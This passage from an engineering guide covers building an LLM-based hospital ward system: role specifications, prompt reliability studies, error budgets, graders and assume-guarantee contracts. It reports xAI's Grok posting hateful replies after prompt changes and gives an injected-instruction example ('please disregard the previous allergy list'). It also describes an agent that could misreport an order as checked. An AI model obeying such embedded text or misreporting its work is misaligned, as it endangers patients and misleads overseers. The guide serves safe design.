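| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

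This scale shows why one label for the whole ward system would be misleading, although hospitals do not use it. The same model writes the summary, which resembles level 1A, and answers patients while a nurse watches and can step in, which resembles level 2B. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's initial policies focus on levels 1 and 2, where a person remains closely involved.

The levels record a person's formal authority, but not whether that person has the time and information to use it. Feigh and Pritchett describe a double bind in which a person remains responsible for an outcome while the automation has authority over the work. Someone who can't judge whether the automation is right has little choice but to trust it.

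### The ward's division, and a review that fails

The builder settles on this division:

| Function | Model | Code | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a record | Writes the summary | Prints coded allergies above it | Doctor consults the full record when in doubt |
| Produce a structured order | Proposes the order | Shows it beside the note and waits for approval | Doctor who wrote the note approves or corrects it |
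| Check an order against the record | Passes it or writes a warning | Compares it with coded allergies | Pharmacist resolves warnings |
| Enforce dose limits | None | Accepts or rejects the order | Doctor corrects a rejected order |
| Answer patients' questions | Drafts the reply | Holds any reply that names a medicine | Nurse reads held replies before they go out |

The doctor who wrote the note reviews the extracted order because nobody else knows what the note was supposed to mean. If each doctor reviews 40 orders a day at 15 seconds each, the reviews take 10 minutes. The pharmacist resolves about 50 warnings a day at three minutes each, which takes two and a half hours. If code holds 100 replies a day and each takes a minute to read, the nurses spend an hour and 40 minutes on them. These figures are assumptions that the builder would have to check on the ward.

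Suppose a wrong order reaches a patient, and the hospital responds by asking the same pharmacist to review all 1,000 orders as well. Reading the note, the order and the relevant part of the record takes about 90 seconds, so reviewing every order would take 25 hours a day. Handling the warnings leaves the pharmacist five and a half hours of an eight-hour shift, or about 20 seconds per order. In that time the pharmacist can see that the drug exists and the dose is ordinary, which the dose-limit software has mostly established already, but can't open the record and discover that this patient's kidneys cannot cope with the usual dose. Doctors may also approve their orders less carefully because they know a pharmacist now reads every one.

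## Setting the model's roles through prompts, tools and configuration

The ward builder has given four functions to "the model", but the weights alone perform none of them. The supplier may offer the same weights to a law firm and a games company. They extract orders only when the ward's software sends them a doctor's note with the right instructions, and a moment later the software may be using them to answer a patient. Engineers therefore allocate each function to a *role specification*, the controlled record of everything that sets the model up for one role.

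### What makes the model an order extractor

When a doctor saves a note, the ward's software assembles a request to the model. The request begins with the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the builder wrote for this role. The software adds the text needed for this call, here the note and the hospital's list of drug names. It also attaches descriptions of any tools the model may use, and settings such as the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model picks each fragment of its reply. When the reply arrives, the software checks its format and puts the order on the doctor's screen.

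The order checker uses the same weights with a different prompt, different outputs and access to the patient's record. A specification for the extractor might look like this (the values are invented):

| Field | Entry for the order extractor |
|---|---|
| Function | Turn a doctor's note into a structured order |
| Model version | The supplier's exact dated version, never "latest" |
| Prompt | Version 7, with 12 instructions and 5 worked examples |
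| Text added at each call | The note; the hospital's list of drugs and abbreviations, version 31 |
| Settings | Temperature 0, so the model picks the likeliest fragment; at most 200 fragments |
| Tools | None |
| Permissions | No access to patients' records or to the pharmacy |
| Inputs | One note of up to 500 characters from a doctor on the ward |
| Outputs | Drug, dose, route, frequency and duration, or "unable to extract" with a reason |

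Software can enforce some of these entries, while the prompt can only make certain behaviour more likely, so the builder should enforce limits in software wherever possible. For example, the extractor can't send an order to the pharmacy because the software gives it no tool to do so. If the builder had supplied the tool and written "never send an order without approval" in the prompt, patients' safety would depend on the model following that sentence every time.

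The text added at each call belongs in the specification because it can change behaviour as much as the prompt can. In July 2025, when users asked xAI's Grok 4 model for its surname, it searched the web, and its searches returned a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI explained the problem and added a line to the prompt saying that responses "must stem from your independent analysis" (quoted in Willison, 2025). On the ward, a wrong entry in the list of abbreviations could produce wrong orders even if the prompt were perfect.

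### Configuration data in avionics

Aircraft makers also run the same program with different data. For example, engine display software might read the maximum safe temperature from a separate file, so that one program serves several engines. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, calls such data a *parameter data item*. *PDI's*, an introduction by the consultancy AFuzion, gives the standard's definition as a data set that influences the software's behaviour without modifying the executable code, and that engineers manage as a separate item.

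Engineers write requirements for the data as they do for the program. According to Pothon's *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (2012), these requirements set the structure of the file, the attributes of each element and, where applicable, the values. The Forum for Aeronautical Software is a user group whose papers are not official guidance. Its topic paper *FTP1034* (2022) explains how engineers then verify the file. The file must contain everything the requirements define and nothing more, and each value must be correct and consistent with the others. At levels A to C, engineers must also show that verification covered every element, for example by linking each element to its test cases and results.

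The ward builder can apply both rules to a role specification. Every instruction in the prompt should have a reason to be there, so the builder should remove "be friendly" from the extractor's prompt, since it was left over from a demonstration. Each remaining instruction should have tests that would detect when the model fails to follow it.

Engineers can change parameter data without verifying the program again, but prompts lack this benefit. As Pothon explains, the data can be verified separately once engineers have shown that the program handles every value within the permitted limits and copes with malformed files. If the engine display works for any limit from 600 to 1,000 degrees, moving the limit from 850 to 860 changes only when one warning appears. Nobody can test a model with every permitted wording of a prompt. The effects of changing a prompt also have no defined limit, and a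 new line about tone might change how the model reads doses. The builder therefore has to repeat all of a role's tests whenever the prompt changes.

DO-178C covers two related arrangements that become relevant when a model sets up roles for itself. *Option-selectable software* has functions that a setting turns on or off, and the applicant must prevent anyone from accidentally selecting an unapproved combination. *User-modifiable software* lets an airline change part of a program after certification. Pothon explains that the applicant and the authority agree on the limits beforehand, and that the authority doesn't review changes within them. If software protects the rest of the program from those changes, engineers must develop it to the same level as the part it protects.

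### How reliably a prompt fixes behaviour

The note "amoxicillin 500 mg tds 7/7" omits the route, which the extractor has to output. If the builder didn't anticipate this case, the model may fill in "oral", which is usually right, or leave the field empty. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this *underspecification*, where the prompt omits an essential requirement and so allows several valid but inconsistent behaviours.

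They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They then wrote prompts that each stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements, and measured how often the outputs of three models met the stated and unstated ones. They marked the outputs using scripts and language models, and the language models' marks matched those of human markers 95.6% of the time.

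Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. In 41.1% of cases, though, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was higher for format requirements (70.7%) than for conditional ones (22.9%), which apply only in particular circumstances. The missing route is a conditional case, so the builder can't count on the model to handle it as the hospital would like. Accuracy also varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt for unstated requirements as for stated ones, and large losses after a model update were almost twice as common.

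Stating every requirement in the prompt can cause a model to miss some of them. When Yang and colleagues stated one requirement at a time, models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B, a smaller open model. Some requirements conflicted, but models also failed to meet others that had no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's accuracy on "use analogies and examples" dropped by 81.3%.

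These averages understate the problem for a role that must meet all its requirements. If each of 19 requirements held 98.7% of the time and failures were independent, all 19 would hold in 78% of outputs. At 85.0% each, all 19 would hold in only about 5%. Real failures are not independent, so these figures are rough, but they show why the builder should count fully correct orders rather than average over the instructions.

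Other researchers have found the same decline. Jaroslawicz and colleagues, in *How many instructions can LLMs follow at once?* (2025), gave 20 models from seven suppliers between 10 and 500 simple rules, each requiring a particular keyword. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the strongest models performed stably up to a threshold, then declined more sharply. A builder who has added instructions without trouble therefore has little assurance that the model will follow the next few. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found that instruction-following rates for a group of open models fell from 56–88% with two instructions to 39–66% with ten. Reworking the answers afterwards recovered at most 7 percentage points with two instructions and 4 with ten.

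Most of the models behind these figures are now old, and current ones can probably follow more instructions before their performance declines. However, *Prompt Design at Scale* (July 2026) still describes the decline as robust and repeatedly replicated, and *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) calls it a "phase transition", or abrupt change. The builder needs to find the threshold for the ward's model and prompt.

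Dividing the work into narrower roles can keep prompts short. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark for agents, found that models generally did worse as instructions grew longer or contained more constraints. It suggests splitting tasks into parts with shorter instructions, which supports using separate prompts for extraction and checking.

Yang and colleagues shortened prompts in another way, by searching for the combination of stated requirements that gave the best results. The search dropped many requirements that the model already met, cutting prompts by 41–45% and raising accuracy by 3.8% on average. This makes requirements harder to trace, because the model can meet one that isn't in the prompt. The builder should keep the full list of requirements outside the prompt and link each one to its tests. Yang and colleagues recommend testing every requirement, stated or not, after each change.

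### When instructions conflict

The system prompt is only part of the text a model receives. Suppliers train models to give it priority over what users write, but the model has to apply that priority by interpreting the text. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) built tests from system prompts that people had published for real chatbots. It reports that models often fail to apply relevant restrictions or to resolve conflicts between the system prompt and the user. Further training on realistic examples helped considerably, as did a technique that amplifies the system prompt's effect on each output. Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved unevenly. The paper concludes that the techniques available in early 2025 did not ensure robustness.

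Conflicts can arise on the ward without anyone attacking the system. A record might include a letter from another hospital that reads "please disregard the previous allergy list". The letter was meant for a doctor, but the order checker might treat the sentence as an instruction and ignore a valid allergy. Telling the model to treat records only as information makes this less likely, and having code compare orders with the coded allergies catches some of the remaining errors.

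Detailed prompts also reduce unwanted habits that a model picked up in training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) ran an automated search for such habits in Claude models, with and without Anthropic's published system prompts. The prompts greatly reduced the failure rates, but not to zero. The number of remaining failures depends on the prompt and the habit, and the builder needs to know it to meet the hospital's target for wrong orders.

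### Grok's prompt changes in 2025

At least three times in 2025, xAI attributed a public failure of Grok to its configuration. Grok has an account on the social network X and replies when users mention it. On 14 May it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, such as why business software is hard to replace. According to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that somebody had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning and had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

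xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Less than two months later, Grok failed again, by a different route. At about 11 pm on 7 July, xAI updated some code that ran before Grok received a post. The update unexpectedly added a set of old instructions to the prompt. Grok went on to post antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and xAI disabled it on X the next afternoon, after 16 hours.

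*Groks instructies*, a web page that reprints xAI's full explanation, lists 11 added instructions. xAI looked for the harmful ones by running *ablations*, experiments in which engineers remove parts of a system to see which matter. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three that xAI blamed. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two were to reflect the tone, context and language of a post, and to "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". A reviewer could easily have approved either. According to xAI, these two caused Grok to follow the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

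xAI may not have identified the whole cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that the company had also changed the published prompt over the 4 July weekend, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI's explanation includes no figures that would separate the effect of that line from the effect of the old instructions.

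The measures that xAI announced in May did not prevent the July failure. Willison found that the sentence about offending people was missing from the history of published prompts, which xAI updated by hand, so anyone reviewing the public file was reading different text from what Grok received. xAI normally tests a new model alone and then with Grok's prompt and tools, but it did not say whether it ran those tests on the July update.

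The ward's software should therefore record each complete request as it goes to the model. Before sending a request, it can also compare the fixed part with the approved role specification and stop if they differ. That check would probably have caught the failures of May and July, provided it ran after all the other code and no one person could change both the prompt and the approved copy.

A later test by The New York Times shows how far a prompt's effects can spread. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, updates to the prompt had moved more than half the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage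 quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). If xAI wanted to push every answer to the right, as the newspaper suggests, the updates had the opposite effect on many of them.

### Roles that an agent assigns while running

On the ward, people write and test every role before the system goes live. Some agents also create roles as they work. The model writes instructions for part of the task, and software starts a copy of the model, called a *sub-agent*, with those instructions and returns its result. Willison notes that Grok Build, xAI's programming agent, has one prompt template for the main agent and another for sub-agents. Engineers can review these templates in advance but not the sub-agents' tasks, which the agent writes as it works.

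Suppose the ward's summariser receives a 400-page record. It could start four copies of itself, give each 100 pages and merge their summaries. That may work well, and all the copies perform the function the builder gave the summariser. But if the order extractor could start copies, it might ask one to check an uncertain order and then report the order as checked. The extractor would then be performing a function that the builder had assigned to a separate role, without a specification or tests for it.

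The builder can keep most of the benefits of fixed roles by letting the agent choose only from a list of approved role specifications, an approach that resembles option-selectable software. The builder tests each role on the list and each combination the agent may use, and software rejects any other role or combination.

If the agent may write new roles, user-modifiable software is the closer precedent. The builder cannot test the new prompts in advance, so has to set limits on them and have ordinary software enforce those limits. Engineers should develop that software to the level of the functions it protects. It needs to limit at least the following:

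- **Functions:** which parts of its work the agent may hand to a copy, and which it must leave to other roles.
- **Tools and permissions:** what a copy may use, which should never exceed what the agent that started it may use.
- **Information:** which records a copy may read, and what it may pass to other copies.
- **Numbers:** how many copies may run, for how long and at what cost, and whether a copy may start more copies.
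- **Results:** where a copy may send its output, and which checks the output must pass before anyone relies on it.

The software should also save the complete instructions and settings for every copy of the model, because an investigator would have no role specification to reconstruct them from.

For the ward, the builder might let the summariser start up to four copies and bar the other three roles from starting any. Each copy could only read part of one patient's record and return text to the summariser. These limits would stop a copy from sending an order, but they wouldn't make its summary complete. A copy with the task "summarise the heart problems" could correctly leave out a penicillin allergy recorded on the same pages, and the summariser would then have no information about the allergy. The builder has to test the summariser with its copies running, on records long enough to make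 it divide the work.

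## Writing requirements for each role that can be verified

A role specification records how the builder sets the model up, but not how well the role has to work. The order extractor could match every field of its specification and still get one order in ten wrong. Each role therefore also needs requirements that can be tested.

Under ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, a good requirement should be necessary, appropriate in its level of detail, unambiguous, complete, singular, feasible, verifiable, correct (true to the need behind it) and conforming to an approved template. *Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements* (Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues, 2024) restates these nine qualities. According to *ReqSeek* (2026), the usual template is a subject, a modal verb, an action and a constraint, with "shall" marking a mandatory requirement. The standards bodies confirmed the current edition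 of the standard, *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2018), in a review that ended in April 2025.

"The model shall summarise accurately" is singular, and the ward needs something like it, but it fails several of the other tests. Its subject is "the model", which performs four roles. It is ambiguous because one doctor may take "accurately" to mean that nothing in the summary is false, and another that nothing important is missing. It is incomplete because it doesn't specify which records the model must handle. Nobody can verify it or judge whether it is feasible, because it sets no figure. *Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells* (2016) describes the language criteria from an earlier edition of the standard, which include subjective language, ambiguous adverbs and non-verifiable terms, and "accurately" arguably falls under all three.

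"The summariser shall never omit an allergy" is clearer but no easier to verify, since no number of tests can prove "never". The *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), advises against unachievable absolutes such as "never" and "100% reliability", and recommends explicit conditions and measurable targets. *UOOR* (2025) finds little guidance in the standard on making a requirement verifiable, beyond the remark that being measurable helps.

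### Rewriting the requirement in stages

The ward's software already prints coded allergies above each summary. The more dangerous omission is an allergy that appears only in free text, such as a letter from another hospital. The builder can write a requirement for that risk by adding one part at a time (the figures are invented):

| Stage | Wording |
|---|---|
| Subject | The summariser, under role specification version 4, |
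| Operational domain | for each typed English record of up to 400 pages about an adult patient on the ward, |
| Observable output | shall name in the summary each drug allergy that the record mentions only in free text. |
| Error definition | A summary is wrong if a pharmacist finds such an allergy in the record and the summary does not name it. |
| Rate | At most 1 in 1,000 summaries of records containing such an allergy may be wrong. |
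| Confidence | The builder shall show this with 95% confidence, on records that it did not use to develop the prompt. |
| Behaviour outside the domain | For any other record, the software shall withhold the summary and tell the doctor to read the record. |

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) describes the operational domain of a learned component through parameters. Here, the parameters are the record's length, language and format, and the patient's age. Somebody must be able to check each parameter for a given record, so "ordinary records" would be too vague.

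The permitted omission rate should be a fraction of the records that contain a free-text allergy. If only 1 record in 20 contains one, a limit of 1 omission per 1,000 summaries of any kind would let the summariser miss the allergy in 1 of every 50 of those records. The builder also needs to state a confidence level, because a component that fails too often can pass a short test by luck. A summariser that fails on 1 record in 50 would get through 100 test records without an error about 13% of the time. Verifying a lower permitted rate at the same confidence level takes more tests.

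The last row is a separate requirement, which the builder allocates to software because the model may not detect an unsuitable record. Code can count pages and detect scanned images, but it may miss a misfiled letter about another patient, so the builder relies on the hospital to file letters correctly.

Katz, Wheatcraft and Ryan, in *System Requirements Definition*, recommend that whoever writes a requirement decide at the same time how to verify it and what counts as success. They also describe marking an uncertain value "to be resolved". The builder should mark the figure of 1 in 1,000 this way until a trial shows that the summariser can achieve it.

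### Specifying what nobody can write as a rule

Engineers often use a learned function because nobody can write the rule it should follow. *Toward Requirements Specification for Machine-Learned Components*, a 2019 position paper by Rahimi and colleagues, gives the example of pedestrians, whom drivers recognise immediately but nobody can define in terms of the pixels in a camera image. Doctors' abbreviations pose the same problem for the ward's extractor.

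A requirement can still define success, because people can often recognise a correct output without being able to state the rule. A pharmacist can read "amoxicillin 500 mg tds 7/7" and tell whether the extracted order matches it. In the slides *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, Pham (2025), a specialist at the FAA, argues that requirements and verification both come from the system level and should not depend on how the developer builds the item. The ward's limit on extraction errors would therefore apply equally to a general-purpose model, a small specialised model or a program, and the builder could compare all three against it.

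Examples then partly replace a written rule, so they need requirements of their own. Rahimi and colleagues propose using a widely accepted benchmark to describe explicitly what the hard concept includes, then comparing the data with that description to find gaps. On the ward, the description would list the forms an order can take, such as a new drug, a changed dose, a cancellation or two drugs in one note. If the test notes include no cancellations, a high score is no evidence that the extractor can handle them.

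AMLAS, short for *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021), turns this into a procedure. Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York developed it, and Bezzecchi and colleagues list it among the work considered for the draft aviation standard. Engineers start from the system's safety requirement for the learned component. From it they derive requirements for the model's performance and robustness to varied inputs, and then for the data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The ward builder can apply the data requirements to its test notes and the worked examples in the prompt, but not to the supplier's training data.

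Another approach uses human performance as the reference. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), Hu and colleagues derive reliability requirements for machine vision from image changes that do not affect how well people see, as Pai describes in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025). The ward builder could add typing errors to notes and find the point at which pharmacists start to misread them. The extractor should still produce the right order up to that point and return "unable to extract" beyond it. This is a reasonable standard for robustness, but not for the overall error rate, since a hospital may need fewer errors than people make.

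According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model in meetings with industry, and expects applicants to write requirements for each and provide evidence that the deployed system meets them. The right-hand column shows how each characteristic applies to the ward.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible requirement for the order extractor |
|---|---|---|
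| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | Every field matches the pharmacist's answer |
| Behaviour | The output for inputs inside and outside the domain | An order for notes inside it, "unable to extract" for others |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error in use | At most 1 wrong order in 1,000 |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the model's output is | 95% confidence that the error rate is within its limit |
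| Sensitivity | How the output changes when the input changes | The same order whatever the capitals, spacing or line breaks |
| Data completeness | Data cover the valid inputs | Test notes include every abbreviation and form of order in the domain |

The FAA developed this list partly out of concern that the draft standard emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. The list's emphasis on evaluation suits the ward builder, who has only the finished role to test. Sensitivity needs some care when the input is text. Changing "mg" to "MG" should not change the order, but changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" adds only one character and must increase the dose tenfold.

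### From a system target to a model target

These methods help engineers decide what to measure, but engineers also need a way to set the required value. Pai found that earlier work did not adequately explain how to derive this value from a system's safety target, and shows one way to do so, with an aircraft emergency braking system as an example. A camera films the taxiway, a neural network checks the images for "No Entry" signs, and software warns the crew when the aircraft approaches one.

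Safety analysts in aviation normally calculate failure probabilities only for hardware, but Pai explains why they also make sense for a network that no longer learns. The same image always produces the same answer, so the network's errors are not random. What varies is which images the camera supplies. The probability of failure is the combined frequency of all the inputs that the network gets wrong:

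P(failure) = sum of P(x) over every input x that the model gets wrong

The failure rate therefore depends on the inputs as well as the model. Suppose the ward's extractor misreads only one abbreviation, which occurs in 1 note in 2,000. Its error rate is 1 in 2,000. If new doctors arrive and the abbreviation starts to appear in 1 note in 100, the error rate rises to 1 in 100, although nobody has changed the model. The operational domain should therefore state how often each kind of input occurs, as well as which kinds are allowed. (Language models can also answer the same prompt differently from run to run, in which case the builder has to average over runs too.)

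For the braking system, analysts classify a failed warning as minor, which permits at most one failure per 1,000 flight hours. They use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, to work out how much of that failure rate can come from sign detection. After adjusting for an average of two signs per flight, Pai derives a limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

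The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the software confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6. The system therefore misses the sign when the network misses it in 7 or more images. If each image has the same probability *p* of a miss, and the misses are independent, the probability of missing the sign is:

P(7 or more misses) = sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i)

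Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals the limit when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, which allows the network to overlook the sign in one image out of ten. At that rate, the system would miss a sign about once in 20,000 taxi operations, a quarter of the limit.

The calculation depends heavily on independence, and consecutive images of the same sign are not independent. Glare that hides the sign in one image may hide it in all 12. In the extreme case, where the network detects a sign in every image or in none, a miss rate of 0.1 per image means missing 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges this problem and argues that engineers may assume independence to set the requirements but not to verify them. Engineers therefore also have to test whole sequences of images against the original limit,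 which Pai keeps as a separate requirement.

### The ward's two error rates

Katz and colleagues call the division of a system-level value among its elements *budgeting*. The ward's budget starts from the hospital's target that at most 1 wrong order in 100,000 reaches a patient. The builder divides it between two roles:

- The extractor shall produce at most 1 wrong order in 1,000.
- The checker shall miss at most 1 in 100 of the wrong orders that the extractor produces.

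Multiplying the two rates gives the target:

P(wrong order reaches patient) = P(extractor errs) × P(checker misses it, given that the extractor erred) = 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

At these rates the extractor would make about one error a day. The two figures are budgeted together, so if the extractor can only achieve 1 in 500, the checker can miss no more than 1 in 200.

The second rate counts only orders that the extractor got wrong. If the builder measured the checker on all orders, a checker that passed everything would be right 99.9% of the time but catch no errors. Testing it on invented wrong orders is better but can still mislead, because the extractor's real errors may be harder to spot, especially for a checker that uses the same model. If the checker misses 1 in 100 invented errors but 1 in 5 real ones, a wrong order will reach a patient every 5 days.

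The budget doesn't count the doctor's approval or the dose limits, which should also catch some errors. But it allocates the whole target to extraction errors, leaving no allowance for a doctor who prescribes the wrong drug because the summary omitted an allergy. The builder should either tighten both rates or measure how many errors the other safeguards catch.

Each limit on errors also needs a second requirement that rules out useless ways of meeting it. An extractor that always answers "unable to extract" never produces a wrong order, and a checker that flags every order never misses a wrong one. The builder could require the extractor to produce an order for at least 98% of notes in its domain, and the checker to flag at most 5% of correct orders. The 5% limit matches the 50 warnings a day that the pharmacist has time to resolve. Pai's example does not yet include such a requirement.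 It covers only scenes that contain a sign, and he notes that leaving out false alarms makes his requirements too optimistic.

### Requirements on open-ended text

A pharmacist can compare an extracted order with one right answer. A reply to a patient has no single right answer, because many different replies could be good. The builder can instead write a *rubric*, a list of questions that a grader answers about each reply. For the ward it might ask:

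- Does every statement about the patient's treatment agree with the record?
- Does the reply avoid telling the patient to stop or change a medicine?
- Does it refer the patient to a nurse if the question describes a new symptom?

The requirement then limits how many replies may fail each question. The builder still needs to test the questions on people. Lubos and colleagues had at least four people judge each requirement and counted it as flawed unless a majority considered it sound. The builder can likewise treat disagreement among nurses as a sign that a question needs rewriting.

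Nurses cannot grade tens of thousands of test replies, so builders often use another language model as the grader. Its errors then become part of the result. Suppose a share *p* of replies is really bad. The grader fails a share *s* of the bad replies, and wrongly fails a share *f* of the good ones. The failure rate it reports is:

reported rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

If 1% of replies are bad, and the grader fails 90% of those and 2% of the good ones, it reports a failure rate of 2.88%. More than two-thirds of the reported failures are good replies. The builder can work backwards to the true rate:

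p = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

This recovers the 1% only if the builder knows *f* precisely. If *f* could be between 1.5% and 2.5%, the same report is consistent with a true rate of about 0.4% to 1.6%. A grader can also make a role look better than it is. For example, if the grader fails only half the bad replies and none of the good ones, a true rate of 1% shows up as 0.5%.

In the study of prompts described earlier, Yang and colleagues used language models to mark outputs, and the models' marks matched people's 95.6% of the time. That is accurate enough to compare two prompts that differ widely, but not to verify a limit of 1 bad reply in 1,000, because the grader would make many more mistakes than the role is allowed. For such a strict limit, people should check every reply the grader marks as a failure, to remove false alarms, and a random sample of those it passes, to estimate how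 many bad replies it misses. The requirement should also name the grader's model version, prompt and rubric, because changing any of them can change the result even when the replies stay the same.

### Whether a general-purpose model can have an operational domain

All these requirements assume an operational domain. Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that general-purpose models don't have one. Their possible applications are too numerous to list, so nobody can assess all the hazards of such a model or show that it is safe in general. She recommends defining a domain for each application. The ward builder can go further and define one for each role, but this works better for some roles than for others.

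It works best for the extractor, whose domain is notes of up to 500 characters written by the ward's doctors about drugs on the hospital's list. Software can check the length and the author before the model receives the note, and can check afterwards that the drug is on the list. The hospital also has thousands of past notes that show how often each kind of note occurs.

Even so, this domain is less precisely defined than the braking system's. That system's designers assumed a taxiing speed of at most 30 knots and a sign no more than 85 metres away, and engineers can test at and between these limits. Text has few measurable limits like these. Two notes of the same length by the same doctor may differ in the one phrase that the model misreads. The builder therefore has to rely more on a large random sample of real notes, with rare forms added deliberately, and can claim that the data are complete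 only for the differences it has thought to list.

The patient answerer's domain is much harder to limit, because a patient can type anything. The builder might restrict it to "questions about the patient's own care", but only a person or another model could decide whether "should I bother with the white ones?" belongs, and either would make mistakes. A nurse must read any reply that names a medicine, but "Yes, you can skip those" names none and would reach the patient unread. The builder should therefore treat the domain as nearly any text, and either test the answerer on that basis or have a nurse read every reply.

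Defining a domain for each role also doesn't help a supplier show that the bare model is safe for any customer. It limits what the ward requires of the model but doesn't change what the model can do, so the supplier still has to address the open-ended list of applications that Khlaaf describes.

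## Stating what each role assumes and guarantees

Two elements can each meet their own requirements and still fail together. Suppose a doctor writes "10 g" by mistake for a drug whose limit is 1,000 mg. The extractor correctly records the number as 10 and the unit as grams. If the dose-limit software reads only the number and treats it as milligrams, it accepts an order for ten times the limit. The software depended on receiving doses in milligrams, but nobody had written that down.

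Engineers record such dependencies in *assume-guarantee contracts*. A contract states what an element assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) sets out the theory for cars, aircraft and other systems whose parts come from many suppliers. According to the paper, rework between manufacturers and suppliers often results from incomplete descriptions of the conditions in which a part will operate. Writing down assumptions exposes incompatibilities that engineers would otherwise discover during integration, when fixing them costs more.

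### Contracts in symbols

A *behaviour* is one complete record of what passes between an element and its surroundings. On the ward it might include a note, the resulting order, the patient's weight and the decision to accept or reject. A contract is a pair C = (A, G), where A is the set of behaviours in which the surroundings comply and G is the set in which the element delivers what it should. If M is the set of behaviours that an element can produce, the element *satisfies* the contract when:

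M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A

Here ¬A means every behaviour outside A. The element must deliver its guarantee whenever its assumptions hold, and the contract requires nothing of it when they don't.

One contract *refines* another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. In symbols, (A′, G′) refines (A, G) when:

A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G

An element that satisfies the refined contract can replace one built to the original. For example, a new extractor can safely replace the old one if it gives the same guarantee and handles notes of up to 800 characters instead of 500. An extractor that sometimes gives doses in grams breaks that guarantee, so it is not a safe replacement even if it misreads fewer notes.

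*Composition* gives the contract for two connected elements:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

Together the elements provide both guarantees. Their surroundings have to satisfy both sets of assumptions, except where one element's guarantee satisfies, or *discharges*, an assumption of the other. The formulas for refinement and composition count every behaviour outside A as part of G, which does not change which elements satisfy a contract. Leonard (2020), in *Book review contracts for system design*, found typographical errors in the monograph's mathematics, so anyone copying its formulas should check them, for example against the version in Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*.

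### An assumption that nobody discharges

The ward's extractor and dose-limit software might have these contracts:

| Element | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Order extractor | A doctor on the ward wrote the note, in at most 500 characters | The order gives the drug and dose in the note, with the dose in milligrams, or reports "unable to extract" |
| Dose-limit software | Any dose it receives is in milligrams; the recorded weight is the patient's current weight | It accepts an order only if the dose is within the limit for that drug and weight |

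When the builder combines the two elements, the extractor's guarantee satisfies the assumption about milligrams. The ward's software can satisfy the extractor's assumption by checking the author and length of each note. The assumption about the patient's weight remains, because neither element can guarantee it.

Suppose a drug's limit is 5 mg per kilogram, and the patient's record lists a weight of 80 kg from an admission two years ago. The patient now weighs 50 kg. The software accepts an order for 400 mg, although the correct limit is 250 mg. Both elements satisfied their contracts, so testing either more thoroughly would not have revealed the problem.

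The builder has to allocate the missing guarantee to somebody. Nurses could weigh each patient on admission and weekly after that, and the software could reject any order that depends on a weight more than seven days old. This still assumes that nurses record each weight for the right patient. The builder should list any such assumption and ask the hospital to accept it or assign somebody to check it.

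### Why the extractor's guarantee is harder to establish

Engineers can prove that the dose-limit software satisfies its contract because its code is simple enough to analyse for every possible input. But no known method can prove from the model's weights that the extractor will produce a correct reply for every note. If the model builds replies of up to 200 text fragments from a set of 100,000, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible replies of full length.

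The builder can limit the guarantee to actions that software can observe, have software enforce it, or state it as a probability. Most contracts for a role will need more than one of these approaches, because each covers different clauses.

### Contracts over tool calls

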